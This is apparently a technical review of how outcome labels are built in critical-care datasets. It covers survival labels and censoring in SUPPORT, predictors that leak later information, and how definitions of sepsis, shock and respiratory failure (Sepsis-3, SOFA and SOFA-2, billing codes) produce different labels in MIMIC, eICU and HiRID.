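Death in hospital has the same strengths and weaknesses as an outcome label in SUPPORT as it does in MIMIC. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* counts 2,328 such deaths among its 8,873 patients, or 26%. By the end of 1994, 68% of the patients had died.

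The *death* column can't serve as a label without the follow-up time, because patients were followed for different lengths of time. A patient who entered in June 1989 could be followed for five and a half years, while the last patient to enter, on 24 January 1994, could be followed for 341 days. Two patients with the same illness who both died two years after entry could therefore have different values in this column. MIMIC-III has a similar problem, because its follow-up depends on the charting software.

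The disability level comes from an interview with the patient or, if that wasn't possible, a relative or other surrogate. Level 1 means no sign of moderate or severe disability. Level 2 means there were at least four activities of daily living, such as washing or dressing, that the patient couldn't manage, or at least five if a surrogate answered. Level 3 is a score of 30 or more on the Sickness Impact Profile, a questionnaire. Patients in a coma or on a breathing tube are at level 4, and those who died within two months are at level 5. The investigators presumably set a higher threshold for surrogates at level 2 because relatives tend to report more disability than patients do. The label for a patient with exactly four such limitations may therefore depend on who was interviewed.

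Some patients survived two months, but neither they nor a surrogate gave an interview, so their disability label is missing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 159 such patients in the full file of 9,105. This looks like a copying error, because Vanderbilt University Medical Center's documentation gives the same number for a teaching sample of 1,000 patients, and its variable list for that sample also shows 159 missing values. If the proportion is the same in the full file, about 1,450 patients have no disability label.

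These patients are unlikely to be typical survivors, since people who are very ill or have no close relatives are harder to interview. The investigators' own disability model had the same limitation, because Wu, Damiano and colleagues (*Predicting future functional status for seriously ill hospitalized*) fitted it to the 1,746 first-phase patients, out of 4,301, who survived two months and completed an interview.

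### How a censored patient enters a survival model

Suppose a man with heart failure, Mr Reyes, joins the study on 1 March 1993 and is still alive when his follow-up ends on 31 December 1994. His label is the pair (670, 0), where 670 is the number of days he was followed and 0 means he was alive at the end. If he had died on that last day, his label would be (670, 1).

A simple model shows how a label of 0 affects the estimated risk of death. It assumes that every patient has the same constant daily risk, h, so the probability of surviving t days is e^(−ht). Researchers estimate h by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. A patient who dies on day t contributes h × e^(−ht) to this calculation, because he survived until then and died on that day. Mr Reyes contributes only e^(−670h), the probability of surviving 670 days, because his label of 0 gives no information about when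 he dies afterwards.

With these contributions, the best estimate of h is the number of deaths divided by the total days of follow-up. Suppose the data contain Mr Reyes, who was followed for 670 days, and two patients who died on days 20 and 310. There are two deaths in 1,000 days, so h is 0.002, or one death per 500 patient-days. If the researcher discards Mr Reyes because his date of death is unknown, the estimate roughly triples, to two deaths in 330 days. If she counts him as dead on day 670, the estimate is 0.003.

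The Cox model, the standard method in survival analysis, allows the risk of death to change over time. At each death, it compares the patient who died with everyone still under observation. Mr Reyes is in the comparison group for the deaths on days 20 and 310, and leaves it after day 670.

Both methods assume that censored patients have the same prospects as similar patients who remain under observation. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) distinguish cases where this holds for everyone from cases where it holds only among patients with the same characteristics, and point out that researchers usually can't tell from the data which is true. The assumption is fairly safe in SUPPORT because follow-up ended on a calendar date unrelated to patients' health. It would fail if many patients had dropped out because they were getting worse.

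A yes-or-no label at six months needs an explicit rule for censoring. A patient who died by day 180 is labeled 1, and a patient with more than 180 days of follow-up is labeled 0, even if he died later. A patient last seen alive on day 50 fits neither label. Counting him as a survivor may mislabel him, but dropping him makes mortality look too high, because a patient who died on day 50 stays in the data. Another option is to give more weight to the patients whose status is known. If a quarter of comparable patients have left observation by day 180, each remaining one counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 patients.

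In SUPPORT, a patient's status at six months should rarely be unknown, since even the last patient to join had 341 days of possible follow-up. Unknown status is a much bigger problem at two years, because it applies to anyone who joined after 31 December 1992 and was alive when follow-up ended at the end of 1994.

Using the *death* column as the six-month label would be a more damaging mistake. *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction* (Versnjak, Welte and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the deaths came after day 252. Since 68% of patients died, this label would mark at least 17% of all patients as dead at six months when they were still alive.

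Papers don't always state which rule they used. Nagaraj and colleagues use SUPPORT in an experiment with added label errors. They say they aim to predict survival at two and six months, but give no rule for censored patients. Their results list 9,696 rows, about half of them positive, so they probably balanced the classes, as they seem to have done with the SAPS II data. If they did so by duplicating patients in the smaller class, the larger class has 4,848 patients, or 53% of the original 9,105. The label is probably death within six months, since SUPPORT's median follow-up of 231 days implies that slightly more than half of its patients survived that long.

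### Forecasts and later events among the predictors

The public file contains the original model's and the physicians' estimates of each patient's chance of surviving two and six months. It also records whether and when the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. A new model that uses these columns as inputs is partly reusing earlier predictions.

Vanderbilt's documentation advises researchers who want a model independent of earlier ones to leave out the original model's estimates and two severity scores calculated on day 3. They will "probably not want to use" the physicians' estimates or the do-not-resuscitate orders either.

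This advice is easy to miss because the code that the UCI repository offers for downloading SUPPORT returns 42 columns as features. Six of the file's 48 columns are the patient number, three outcomes (death, death in hospital and disability), the length of stay and the follow-up time. The 42 features must therefore include all the forecasts and do-not-resuscitate columns, as well as the hospital charges, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

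Another of these columns is the average TISS score, a measure of treatment intensity, over days 3 to 25. This average isn't available to a model that makes its forecast on day 3. About a quarter of patients had died by day 26, so for many of them the average includes treatment they received while dying.

Versnjak and colleagues fitted their models to 67 features, including the estimates from physicians and from the original model. TISS and do-not-resuscitate orders were important influences on predicted mortality at every time horizon. They consider the short-term influence of TISS clinically sensible because the score is meant to reflect short-term risk. But a do-not-resuscitate order often records a judgement that the patient is dying, and it also makes death more likely if the heart stops. We can infer little from either finding about how well the model would do on day 3 with only the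 information available then.

The version of SUPPORT in the R package casebase leaves out the forecasts and the do-not-resuscitate orders but keeps the two severity scores and TISS. According to R Documentation's *Study to Understand Prognoses Preferences Outcomes and Risks of Treatment*, the package's developers also removed death in hospital because it is directly informative about death. However, they kept the number of days from study entry to discharge, which should equal the survival time for patients who died in hospital, and the example code on the same page uses it as a predictor.

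Many laboratory results are also missing. In the sample of 1,000 patients, albumin is missing for 378, bilirubin for 297 and urine output for 517. The advice to fill in normal values is presumably based on the reasonable assumption that physicians are less likely to order a test when they expect a normal result. But some patients were probably untested for other reasons, for instance because they were close to death and the result would not have changed their care. After the replacement, more than a third of the patients have an albumin of exactly 3.5, and a flexible model can learn to treat that value as a sign that nobody ordered the test. The labels are unaffected, but the model's predictions then depend partly on physicians' testing habits in the early 1990s.

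### Different versions of the dataset

| Version | Patients | Predictors | Forecasts or later information included |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI repository | 9,105 | 42 | Model and physician estimates, do-not-resuscitate orders, TISS, charges |
| casebase (R) | 9,104 | 32 | TISS, length of stay |
| DeepSurv extract | 8,873 | 14 | None |

The smallest version in the table comes from the 2018 paper on DeepSurv, a neural-network form of the Cox model. According to Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, DeepSurv's developers chose 14 features: age, sex, race, number of other illnesses, diabetes, dementia, cancer and seven physiological measures. The developers dropped all 232 patients with a missing value. Most of these patients probably had no white blood cell count, since it is missing for 2.4% of the teaching sample and the other chosen measures are nearly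 complete.

This extract avoids the forecasts and the normal fill-in values. But it also leaves out the disease group, so although it records cancer and dementia, it doesn't directly record whether a patient was in a coma or had heart failure. Knaus and colleagues' model used both diagnosis and neurological function. A lower score on the extract than on the full file is therefore expected and doesn't mean the method is worse.

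Papers often give only the name SUPPORT, without saying which version of the data they use. *KESurv* uses the 8,873 patients with 14 predictors, while *ADHAM* (2025) reports 23 predictors for the same number of patients, perhaps because it counts each category of a variable separately. *TabSurv* (2026) uses all 9,105 patients and 67 features. *A Scalable Nonparametric Continuous-Time Survival Model through Numerical Quadrature* (2026) describes SUPPORT2 as data from the second phase alone, but SUPPORT2 is the full file, with patients from both phases.

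The extract remains popular because the Python package pycox supplies it ready for use. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) uses this copy to test AI agents on medical research tasks. The copy's columns have generic names, so a user can't tell from the file which one is age and which is sodium, and is unlikely to notice a clinically absurd result.

### SUPPORT as a survival benchmark

Most papers on survival models report the C-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died first. Mr Reyes, censored on day 670, forms a comparable pair with a patient who died on day 310 but not with one who died on day 900, because nobody knows whether he lived that long.

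The C-index depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model that predicts every patient will live twice as long as they really do has a perfect C-index. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that didn't match their stated aims, often without stating or justifying what they assumed about censoring. Such a mismatch is a serious problem for SUPPORT, whose original purpose was to give physicians and families a probability of survival, because knowing that a patient ranks above another is little help to a family deciding about intensive care.

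The Brier score measures how close predicted probabilities are to actual outcomes. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving a year, its squared error is 0.09 if the patient survives and 0.49 if not. Researchers average this error over patients and, in the integrated version, over time. Dening and colleagues compared ten methods on 49 datasets, including the 8,873-patient extract of SUPPORT, and chose each model's settings by different measures. When they used the integrated Brier score instead of the C-index, several complex models gave much better probabilities and ranked patients almost as well.

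They also found that unexplained differences between datasets accounted for 67% of the variation in the C-index. The method, how its settings were chosen, and measured features of the dataset, such as its size, together accounted for 23%. Versnjak and colleagues' results on SUPPORT fit this pattern. All twelve of their models scored between 0.80 and 0.83, and the ordinary Cox model, which dates from 1972, scored 0.80. These differences are too small to be a strong reason to prefer one method, especially since the choice of which columns to keep could change the score more. In the original study, for example, adding the physicians' estimates raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82.

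The patients entered hospital between 1989 and 1994, and treatment for several of their illnesses has changed since. The same measurements may therefore now go with a different chance of survival, although this doesn't make the labels wrong. Versnjak and colleagues use SUPPORT mainly to compare methods, and warn that the risk factors their model identifies may not fully apply to current practice.

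## How sepsis, shock and respiratory failure labels are computed

MIMIC, eICU and HiRID have no field for when a patient's sepsis, shock or respiratory failure began, so researchers compute the label. They usually do this from billing codes, a clinical definition such as Sepsis-3, or the start of a treatment.

### Billing codes

After a patient leaves an American hospital, coders read the notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) so that the hospital can bill for the stay. The ninth edition, ICD-9, which hospitals used until the end of September 2015, has the codes 995.91 for sepsis, 995.92 for severe sepsis and 785.52 for septic shock. *Sentiment Analysis Based on the Nursing Notes on In-Hospital 28-Day Mortality* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used these three codes to find sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Acute respiratory failure has the code 518.81.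 Later admissions in MIMIC-IV have ICD-10 codes, so a study of that database needs a list of codes from each edition.

A coded label is easy to compute and needs no laboratory results. But the code applies to the whole hospital admission and doesn't record when the condition began. A patient who arrived with sepsis has the same label as one who developed it on day 12, so the code can't be used as the label for predicting onset. The code also depends on the doctors' wording. If they wrote "pneumonia with low blood pressure", the coder has no grounds for assigning a sepsis code, whatever the measurements show.

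The definition of sepsis has also changed. Code 995.91 is for an infection with signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, but no organ failure. In 2016 an international panel published a new definition, Sepsis-3, which dropped the category of severe sepsis and limited "sepsis" to infections that cause organ failure. Every patient in MIMIC-III left hospital before then, so a patient correctly coded 995.91 may not have had sepsis under the current definition.

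### Sepsis-3

Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Databases don't record a dysregulated response directly, so the definition comes with criteria that researchers can check. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* list these as a suspected or documented infection and an acute rise of at least two points in the SOFA score.

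Doctors who suspect an infection usually have blood or another fluid cultured for bacteria and give antibiotics, so researchers look for this pair of events. In *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis*, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if antibiotics followed a culture within 72 hours or a culture followed antibiotics within 24 hours. The time of suspicion is usually the earlier of the two events, as in *Quantitative capillary refill time predicts sepsis in patients with suspected infection*.

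European intensive care specialists published the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score in 1996, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24. The table shows the main thresholds of the original score but leaves out urine output and some drugs.

| Organ system | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
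|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (PaO2/FiO2, mmHg) | Below 400 | Below 300 | Below 200, on a ventilator | Below 100, on a ventilator |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg | Dobutamine or low-dose dopamine | Norepinephrine up to 0.1 µg/kg/min | Norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5.0 or more |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12.0 or more |
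| Clotting (platelets, thousands/µL) | Below 150 | Below 100 | Below 50 | Below 20 |
| Brain (Glasgow Coma Scale) | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | 3–5 |

PaO2/FiO2 is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low value means the lungs transfer oxygen poorly. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Norepinephrine is the most common vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15.

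*Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* turns the two criteria into an hourly rule for MIMIC-III. The window starts 48 hours before the time of suspicion, or when the data begin if that is later, and ends 24 hours after suspicion or when the patient leaves the ICU. The SOFA score at the start of the window is the baseline. Sepsis begins in the first hour when the score is at least two points above baseline, and patients whose scores never rise that far are labeled 0.

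A shorter score, qSOFA, gives one point each for low systolic blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. Sepsis-3 uses it only to screen patients outside the ICU, but *Sepsis Definitions* describes a score of two or more as the Sepsis-3 test for sepsis. A researcher who followed that description would compute a different label and still call it Sepsis-3.

Septic shock is a more severe form of sepsis. Patients meet the definition if they need a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or above and have a lactate level above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluids. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Charts record how much fluid a patient received but not whether it was adequate, so researchers have to choose an amount to count as adequate or ignore that part of the definition.

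### Onset defined by treatment or measurements

A simpler method sets the onset at the time staff start treating the condition. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, use two such tasks from MIMIC-III. The onset of shock is when the patient first receives a vasopressor, and the onset of acute respiratory failure is when a machine first pushes air into the patient's lungs. The model uses data from the first four hours in the ICU to predict whether the onset comes later. About 4% of the 19,342 ICU stays in the shock task are positive, as are about 4.5% of the 15,873 in the respiratory failure task.

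Labels based on vasopressor use or ventilation need no laboratory tests, and staff usually chart the start of a drip or a ventilator fairly precisely. But the onset depends on when a doctor decides to treat, so a patient whose doctor starts norepinephrine at a higher blood pressure will have an earlier onset. Ventilation is also routine after major surgery, so a patient with healthy lungs can have a positive label. Vasopressor use doesn't show the cause of shock either, since doctors use the same drugs for infection, bleeding and heart failure.

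The group that created HiRID defined circulatory failure using both measurements and treatment. A patient meets the definition if lactate is at least 2 mmol/L and either mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg or lower or the patient is receiving a drug to support the circulation. This resembles the definition of septic shock without the requirement for infection. It can detect a patient whose pressure has fallen before anyone starts a drug, but staff measure lactate only every few hours, so researchers have to estimate the values in between.

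Measurements can also define respiratory failure. Yèche and colleagues' HiRID benchmark defines it as a PaO2/FiO2 ratio below 300, whether or not the patient is on a ventilator.

### One patient under each rule

Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, shows how much the rules can differ. A nurse in the emergency department takes her blood for a culture three hours before she reaches the ICU. Mrs Hale gets her first dose of antibiotics an hour later and stays on them for a week. The table starts when she arrives in the ICU and uses the latest value of each measurement. Her platelets, bilirubin and consciousness are normal throughout.

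| Hour in the ICU | New information in the chart | SOFA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PaO2/FiO2 320, creatinine 1.9, mean arterial pressure 74 | 2 |
| 5 | Mean arterial pressure 66 | 3 |
| 6 | PaO2/FiO2 240 | 4 |
| 8 | Mean arterial pressure 63, lactate 2.6 | 4 |
| 9 | Norepinephrine starts at 0.05 µg/kg/min | 6 |
| 12 | Lactate 2.4 after two litres of fluid | 6 |
| 14 | Ventilator starts, PaO2/FiO2 180 | 7 |

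For Sepsis-3, the time of suspicion is the blood culture at hour −3. The window would open at hour −51, but her charted measurements begin at hour 0, so her baseline is her score of 2 on arrival. Her score reaches 4 at hour 6, which is the onset of sepsis. If a researcher instead assumes that she was healthy before she came to hospital, with a baseline of 0, she already meets the criteria at hour 0.

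The HiRID rule puts the onset of circulatory failure at hour 8, when her blood pressure is low and her lactate is high. She starts norepinephrine at hour 9, so a treatment-based rule puts the onset of shock then. Septic shock begins at hour 12 if the researcher requires a high lactate after fluids. At discharge, her doctors write "pneumonia with respiratory failure" in the summary. The coder enters 518.81 but none of the sepsis codes.

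The last column gives the label a researcher would use to score a prediction that a model makes at hour 2 about the next six hours.

| Rule | Label for the stay | Onset | Label at hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes for sepsis or septic shock | 0 | None | Not available |
| Sepsis-3, baseline on arrival | 1 | Hour 6 | 1 |
| Sepsis-3, baseline of 0 | 1 | Hour 0 | Excluded, already septic |
| HiRID circulatory failure | 1 | Hour 8 | 1 |
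| Start of a vasopressor | 1 | Hour 9 | 0 |
| Septic shock | 1 | Hour 12 | 0 |
| PaO2/FiO2 below 300 | 1 | Hour 6 | 1 |
| Billing code for respiratory failure | 1 | None | Not available |
| Start of a ventilator | 1 | Hour 14 | 0 |

An alarm for shock at hour 2 would be correct under the HiRID rule and false under the vasopressor rule, although the two rules place the onset only an hour apart. The onsets for respiratory failure differ by eight hours.

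### Choices that the definitions leave open

Two teams can both follow Sepsis-3 and still produce different labels, because the definition doesn't settle several details that the code must.

**Time windows.** The limits of 72 and 24 hours for pairing cultures with antibiotics are common but not universal. *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics in patients* requires broad-spectrum antibiotics to start within 48 hours of a blood culture and continue for at least four days. *FedSepsis* requires at least two doses. If Mrs Hale's doctors had stopped her antibiotics after one dose, she would not meet its definition of suspected infection, though she would still meet one that accepts any dose. *FedSepsis* also sets the onset at the latest time window in which the patient meets both criteria, instead of at the first hour of organ dysfunction.

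The data also limit the precision of these windows. The prescriptions table in MIMIC-III gives the date a drug started but not the hour, so the time of suspicion can be wrong by most of a day when the antibiotic came first. *Prediction of Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* notes that version 1.3 of MIMIC-III underreports negative cultures. A patient who received antibiotics and had a negative culture may then appear to have had no culture, and the pairing rule labels her 0. In eICU, many hospitals have no culture results, so researchers can't apply the pairing rule to much of the data.

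Sepsis-3 requires a rise in SOFA score, so the label depends on the baseline score. *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* assumes a baseline of zero before the ICU. *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics in patients* uses the best values from the previous three months. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* uses a recent stable period for patients with chronic conditions. That study excluded 11 of its 562 patients because their baseline was unclear.

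Assuming a baseline SOFA score of zero counts chronic illness as new organ failure. If Mrs Hale has had a creatinine of 1.9 for years, one of her two points on arrival is unrelated to her pneumonia. *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2023) included anyone in MIMIC-III with a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2, and mentions no baseline. These criteria selected 20,318 patients, about half of the adults in the database. Some of them probably had an infection and a long-standing organ problem, but no sepsis.

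Using the score on arrival as the baseline causes the opposite error. If a woman reaches the ICU with severe sepsis and a score of 9, then slowly recovers, her score never rises two points above the baseline, so her label is 0 although she was sicker than Mrs Hale.

Most researchers computing a SOFA score give a missing measurement 0 points, as if the result were normal. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, recommend this for the first day and carry the last value forward after that. They had all the measurements for 116,481 (12%) of the 1,002,956 patients whose total score they analysed. Of the patients with complete measurements, 19.3% died in the ICU, compared with 9.5% of the whole group. This supports the assumption behind SUPPORT's fill-in values, that most of the missing results would have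 been normal.

Scoring missing measurements as normal is riskier when the researcher needs the hour of onset. Suppose Mrs Hale's PaO2/FiO2 had been 240 since she arrived, her blood pressure had stayed normal, and nobody had tested her arterial blood until hour 6. Her score would jump from 1 to 3 at that hour, and the rule would record the onset of sepsis even though her condition had not changed.

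Sedation creates a similar problem. A sedated patient on a ventilator may score 3 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which is worth four SOFA points, because of the drugs rather than brain dysfunction. A researcher can use the last score before sedation, but many patients arrive already sedated.

A patient who arrives from another hospital on norepinephrine appears to go into shock at hour 0, but the true onset may have been a day earlier, in a chart that the database doesn't contain. Onset tasks usually exclude such patients because there is nothing left to predict, which removes some of the sickest people from the test. Surgery needs a separate rule, since surgeons often give a dose of antibiotics to prevent infection rather than treat it. *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* ignores single doses given in the operating room, presumably for this reason.

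### What SOFA-2 changes

In October 2025, Ranzani and colleagues published SOFA-2, the first revision of the score since 1996. They developed it with a panel of 60 experts and data from 3.34 million ICU admissions in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the range of 0 to 24, but changes many thresholds and adds modern treatments, such as high-flow oxygen and mechanical heart pumps. It predicts death in the ICU about as well as the original, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.77.

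Patients now score their first lung point when their PaO2/FiO2 falls to 300, instead of just under 400, and further points at 225, 150 and 75. If there is no blood gas test, researchers can use the oxygen saturation from a finger sensor, which almost every ICU patient has. A platelet count now scores 4 points at 50,000 per microlitre instead of below 20,000. Patients on dialysis for kidney failure score 4 kidney points, even if dialysis has lowered their creatinine.

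The change to the circulation score matters most for labels. Under the original score, a patient with low blood pressure has 1 point and gains 2 more as soon as she starts a low dose of norepinephrine, which is enough by itself to set the onset of sepsis. Under SOFA-2, norepinephrine up to 0.2 µg/kg/min scores 2 points, so she gains only 1, and only if the infusion lasts at least an hour. The onset of sepsis will so coincide less often with the start of a vasopressor.

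Under SOFA-2, Mrs Hale has 1 point on arrival, 2 at hour 5 and 3 at hour 6. With her arrival score as the baseline, sepsis still begins at hour 6. With a baseline of zero, onset moves from hour 0 to hour 5, so an onset-prediction task would no longer exclude her.

Ranzani and colleagues compared SOFA-2 with the original SOFA in 289,000 patients from eICU, after excluding hospitals that did not report vasopressors. Their copy of eICU is larger than the public version because it includes patients from 2021 and 2022. The total score on the first day was lower with SOFA-2 in 40% of patients, higher in 11% and the same in 49%. These percentages don't measure how many patients would gain or lose a sepsis label, which depends on how the score changes and on whether the patient had a suspected infection.

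*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* points out that Ranzani and colleagues did not evaluate SOFA-2 specifically in patients with sepsis. The Sepsis-3 panel also chose its two-point threshold using the original SOFA. Researchers have nonetheless begun to compute SOFA-2 on public datasets, including MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. A paper that reports "Sepsis-3 labels" now needs to state which version of SOFA it used.

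### Two tasks called shock prediction

Some models described as predicting shock estimate whether a patient will develop it, while others estimate whether a patient who already has it will die. Tjandra and Wiens's vasopressor task is about onset. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* also predicts onset, in patients admitted to a cardiac ICU with a heart attack or worsening heart failure. Nagaraj and colleagues' two datasets, shock_mimic and shock_eicu, are for predicting death in patients who already have shock.

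Nagaraj and colleagues cite *Optimized Risk Score to Predict Mortality in Patients With Cardiogenic Shock* (Yamga, Mantena and colleagues, 2023) as the source of these datasets. Yamga and colleagues started with adults in cardiac ICUs and kept those at stage C or worse on a scale from the Society for Cardiovascular Angiography & Interventions. A patient reached stage C if creatinine doubled within 24 hours, lactate exceeded 2 mmol/L, or the patient received a vasoactive drug, such as a vasopressor. This left 8,815 of 29,626 patients in eICU and 2,237 of 6,802 in MIMIC-III. The outcome was death in hospital, which occurred in 13.5% of the eICU group and 22.8% of the MIMIC-III group.

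This rule doesn't require the heart to be the cause of the shock. If Mrs Hale had gone to the cardiac unit because the medical ICU was full, she would have counted as a case of cardiogenic shock because she received norepinephrine. Yamga and colleagues chose not to use the admission diagnosis because both databases record it inconsistently. But only 305 of their 2,237 MIMIC-III patients had an admission diagnosis of cardiogenic shock, heart failure, angina or heart attack. Some of the others surely had heart disease that the free-text diagnosis didn't mention, but many probably had sepsis or another cause of shock. For those patients, the death label may be correct, but they are wrongly described as having cardiogenic shock.

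Nagaraj and colleagues describe the outcome as death in the ICU and the measurements as taken before the shock. This doesn't match Yamga and colleagues' study, which used death in hospital and measurements from the first 24 hours in the ICU. shock_mimic also looks too large, since its 15,254 rows are more than twice the number of patients in MIMIC-III's cardiac unit, including those without shock.

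The row counts are about double the numbers of survivors. In Yamga and colleagues' eICU group, 7,627 patients survived to discharge, and shock_mimic has exactly twice as many rows, 15,254. Their MIMIC-III group had a mortality of 22.8%, which leaves about 1,727 survivors, and shock_eicu has 3,456 rows, or twice 1,728. Nagaraj and colleagues almost certainly balanced the classes by adding copies of the deaths or artificial patients resembling them. They seem to have balanced the SAPS II and SUPPORT data too. The two names also seem to be swapped, so that shock_mimic contains the eICU patients and shock_eicu contains the MIMIC-III patients.

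If this is right, the label in both datasets is in-hospital death, because the matching figures count patients who survived to hospital discharge. The 7,627 positive rows in shock_mimic would then come from 1,188 patients who died, about six rows each.

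## Studies that compare label definitions or check them against charts

Mrs Hale had sepsis under some rules and not under others. Researchers measure how often this happens by applying several rules to the same patients and counting the disagreements. They have people read the charts to find out which rule is right.

### Six sepsis criteria in one group of patients

For the main comparison in MIMIC-III, researchers started with 23,620 adult ICU admissions in Boston between 2008 and 2012. They excluded groups such as repeat admissions and cardiac surgery patients, then applied Sepsis-3 and five other criteria to the remaining 11,791 admissions.

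| Criterion | Share of patients with sepsis | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 49.1% | 5,790 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 31.9% | 3,760 |
| Angus list of billing codes | 28.6% | 3,370 |
| Martin list of billing codes | 14.7% | 1,730 |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | 11.0% | 1,300 |
| Explicit sepsis codes | 9.0% | 1,060 |

Definitions that selected fewer patients tended to select sicker ones. In-hospital mortality was 14.5% under Sepsis-3 and 30.1% under the explicit codes. If everyone with an explicit code also met Sepsis-3, mortality among the other Sepsis-3 patients was about 11%. Doctors and coders seem to record sepsis mainly in the patients who are most obviously ill.

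Given these shares, at most 18% of the Sepsis-3 patients can have an explicit code, and the two labels must differ for at least 40% of all patients. Both labels are meant to identify infection with organ failure, so one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Their noise rates therefore add up to at least 40%, and at least one of them is 20% or more. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it sets no upper limit on the errors because both labels can be wrong about the same patient.

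Half of the patients meet the Sepsis-3 criteria largely because organ dysfunction is common in an ICU. In this group, 59.9% of patients had a suspected infection and 75.2% had a SOFA score of at least 2. If the two were unrelated, 45% of patients would have both, and 49.1% actually did. The label therefore depends mostly on whether the staff suspected an infection.

Other researchers can reproduce this label if they copy the method. *The association between four scoring systems and 30-day mortality* did so in MIMIC-III and found 5,784 patients, almost exactly 49.1% of 11,791. But two other papers that use MIMIC-III and describe their patients as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 apply different rules. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* requires a culture, antibiotics and a rise of two points in the SOFA score. *Using machine learning methods to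 predict in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* identifies infections from the Angus codes and requires a SOFA score above 2, but does not mention a rise.

### Similar totals, different patients

Two definitions can flag similar numbers of patients but flag different patients. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients*, which uses data from outside MIMIC and eICU, compares Sepsis-3 with the definition used by MARS, a Dutch research project on sepsis. Among 501 patients who caught an infection in the ICU, 52% had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 54% under the MARS definition, but the two definitions gave the same label to only 58% of patients. Two unrelated labels with those frequencies would match in about 50% of patients, so kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.16.

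Among 1,081 patients who already had an infection on admission, Sepsis-3 flagged 90% and the MARS definition 60%. The two definitions agreed on 64% of patients, which gives a similar kappa of 0.14. A paper that shows only that its label's prevalence matches earlier work therefore gives little evidence that the label is valid.

Sepsis is rarer outside the ICU, which makes overall agreement between definitions look better than it is. In *Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria*, Yu, Lyons and colleagues applied several definitions to 286,759 hospital encounters in St. Louis. Sepsis-3 flagged 21,550 encounters and the CDC's definition flagged 12,494, with 7,763 flagged by both. The two labels agree on 94% of encounters, mostly because the great majority meet neither definition. Of the encounters flagged by at least one definition, 30% were flagged by both.

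The choice of reference also determines which label counts as wrong when two disagree. *A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) uses Sepsis-3 as the standard for judging labels from ICD-10 codes in more than 22,000 ICU patients in MIMIC-IV. A patient with a sepsis code who doesn't meet Sepsis-3 is therefore a false positive, but would be a case that Sepsis-3 missed if the codes were the standard.

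### Onset times and benchmark scores

Researchers who use the same sepsis criteria can still disagree about when sepsis began. In an experiment on MIMIC-III, researchers set the onset at the rise in SOFA score, at the time when staff suspected an infection, or at the earlier of the two. They excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of ICU admission, which left between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the onset definition.

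They trained boosted decision trees, a neural network and a form of the Cox model on each version. Under the same definition, the best model's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the worst model's. Changing the definition changed a model's AUROC by up to 0.06. The worst model, with onset defined as the time of suspicion, scored higher than the best model with onset defined as the earlier of the two events. A reader who found these two results in separate papers would wrongly conclude that the worst model was better.

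Much of this effect came from differences in which patients were included, rather than from the hour of onset. Dating onset from the earlier event puts more onsets in the first four hours, so it excludes more patients. When the researchers applied the same exclusions to the other definitions, scores fell and the differences between definitions shrank. Patients who develop sepsis soon after arrival are probably easier to identify, so removing them makes the task harder.

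### Sepsis labels with SOFA-2

*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied Sepsis-3 twice to 74,615 adults with suspected infection, once with the original SOFA score and once with SOFA-2. Of these patients, 48,460 came from MIMIC-IV, 19,384 from eICU and 6,771 from AmsterdamUMCdb.

| Sepsis according to | Share of patients | ICU mortality |
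|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 45.2% | 15.6% |
| SOFA-2 only | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Original SOFA only | 3.5% | 8.3% |
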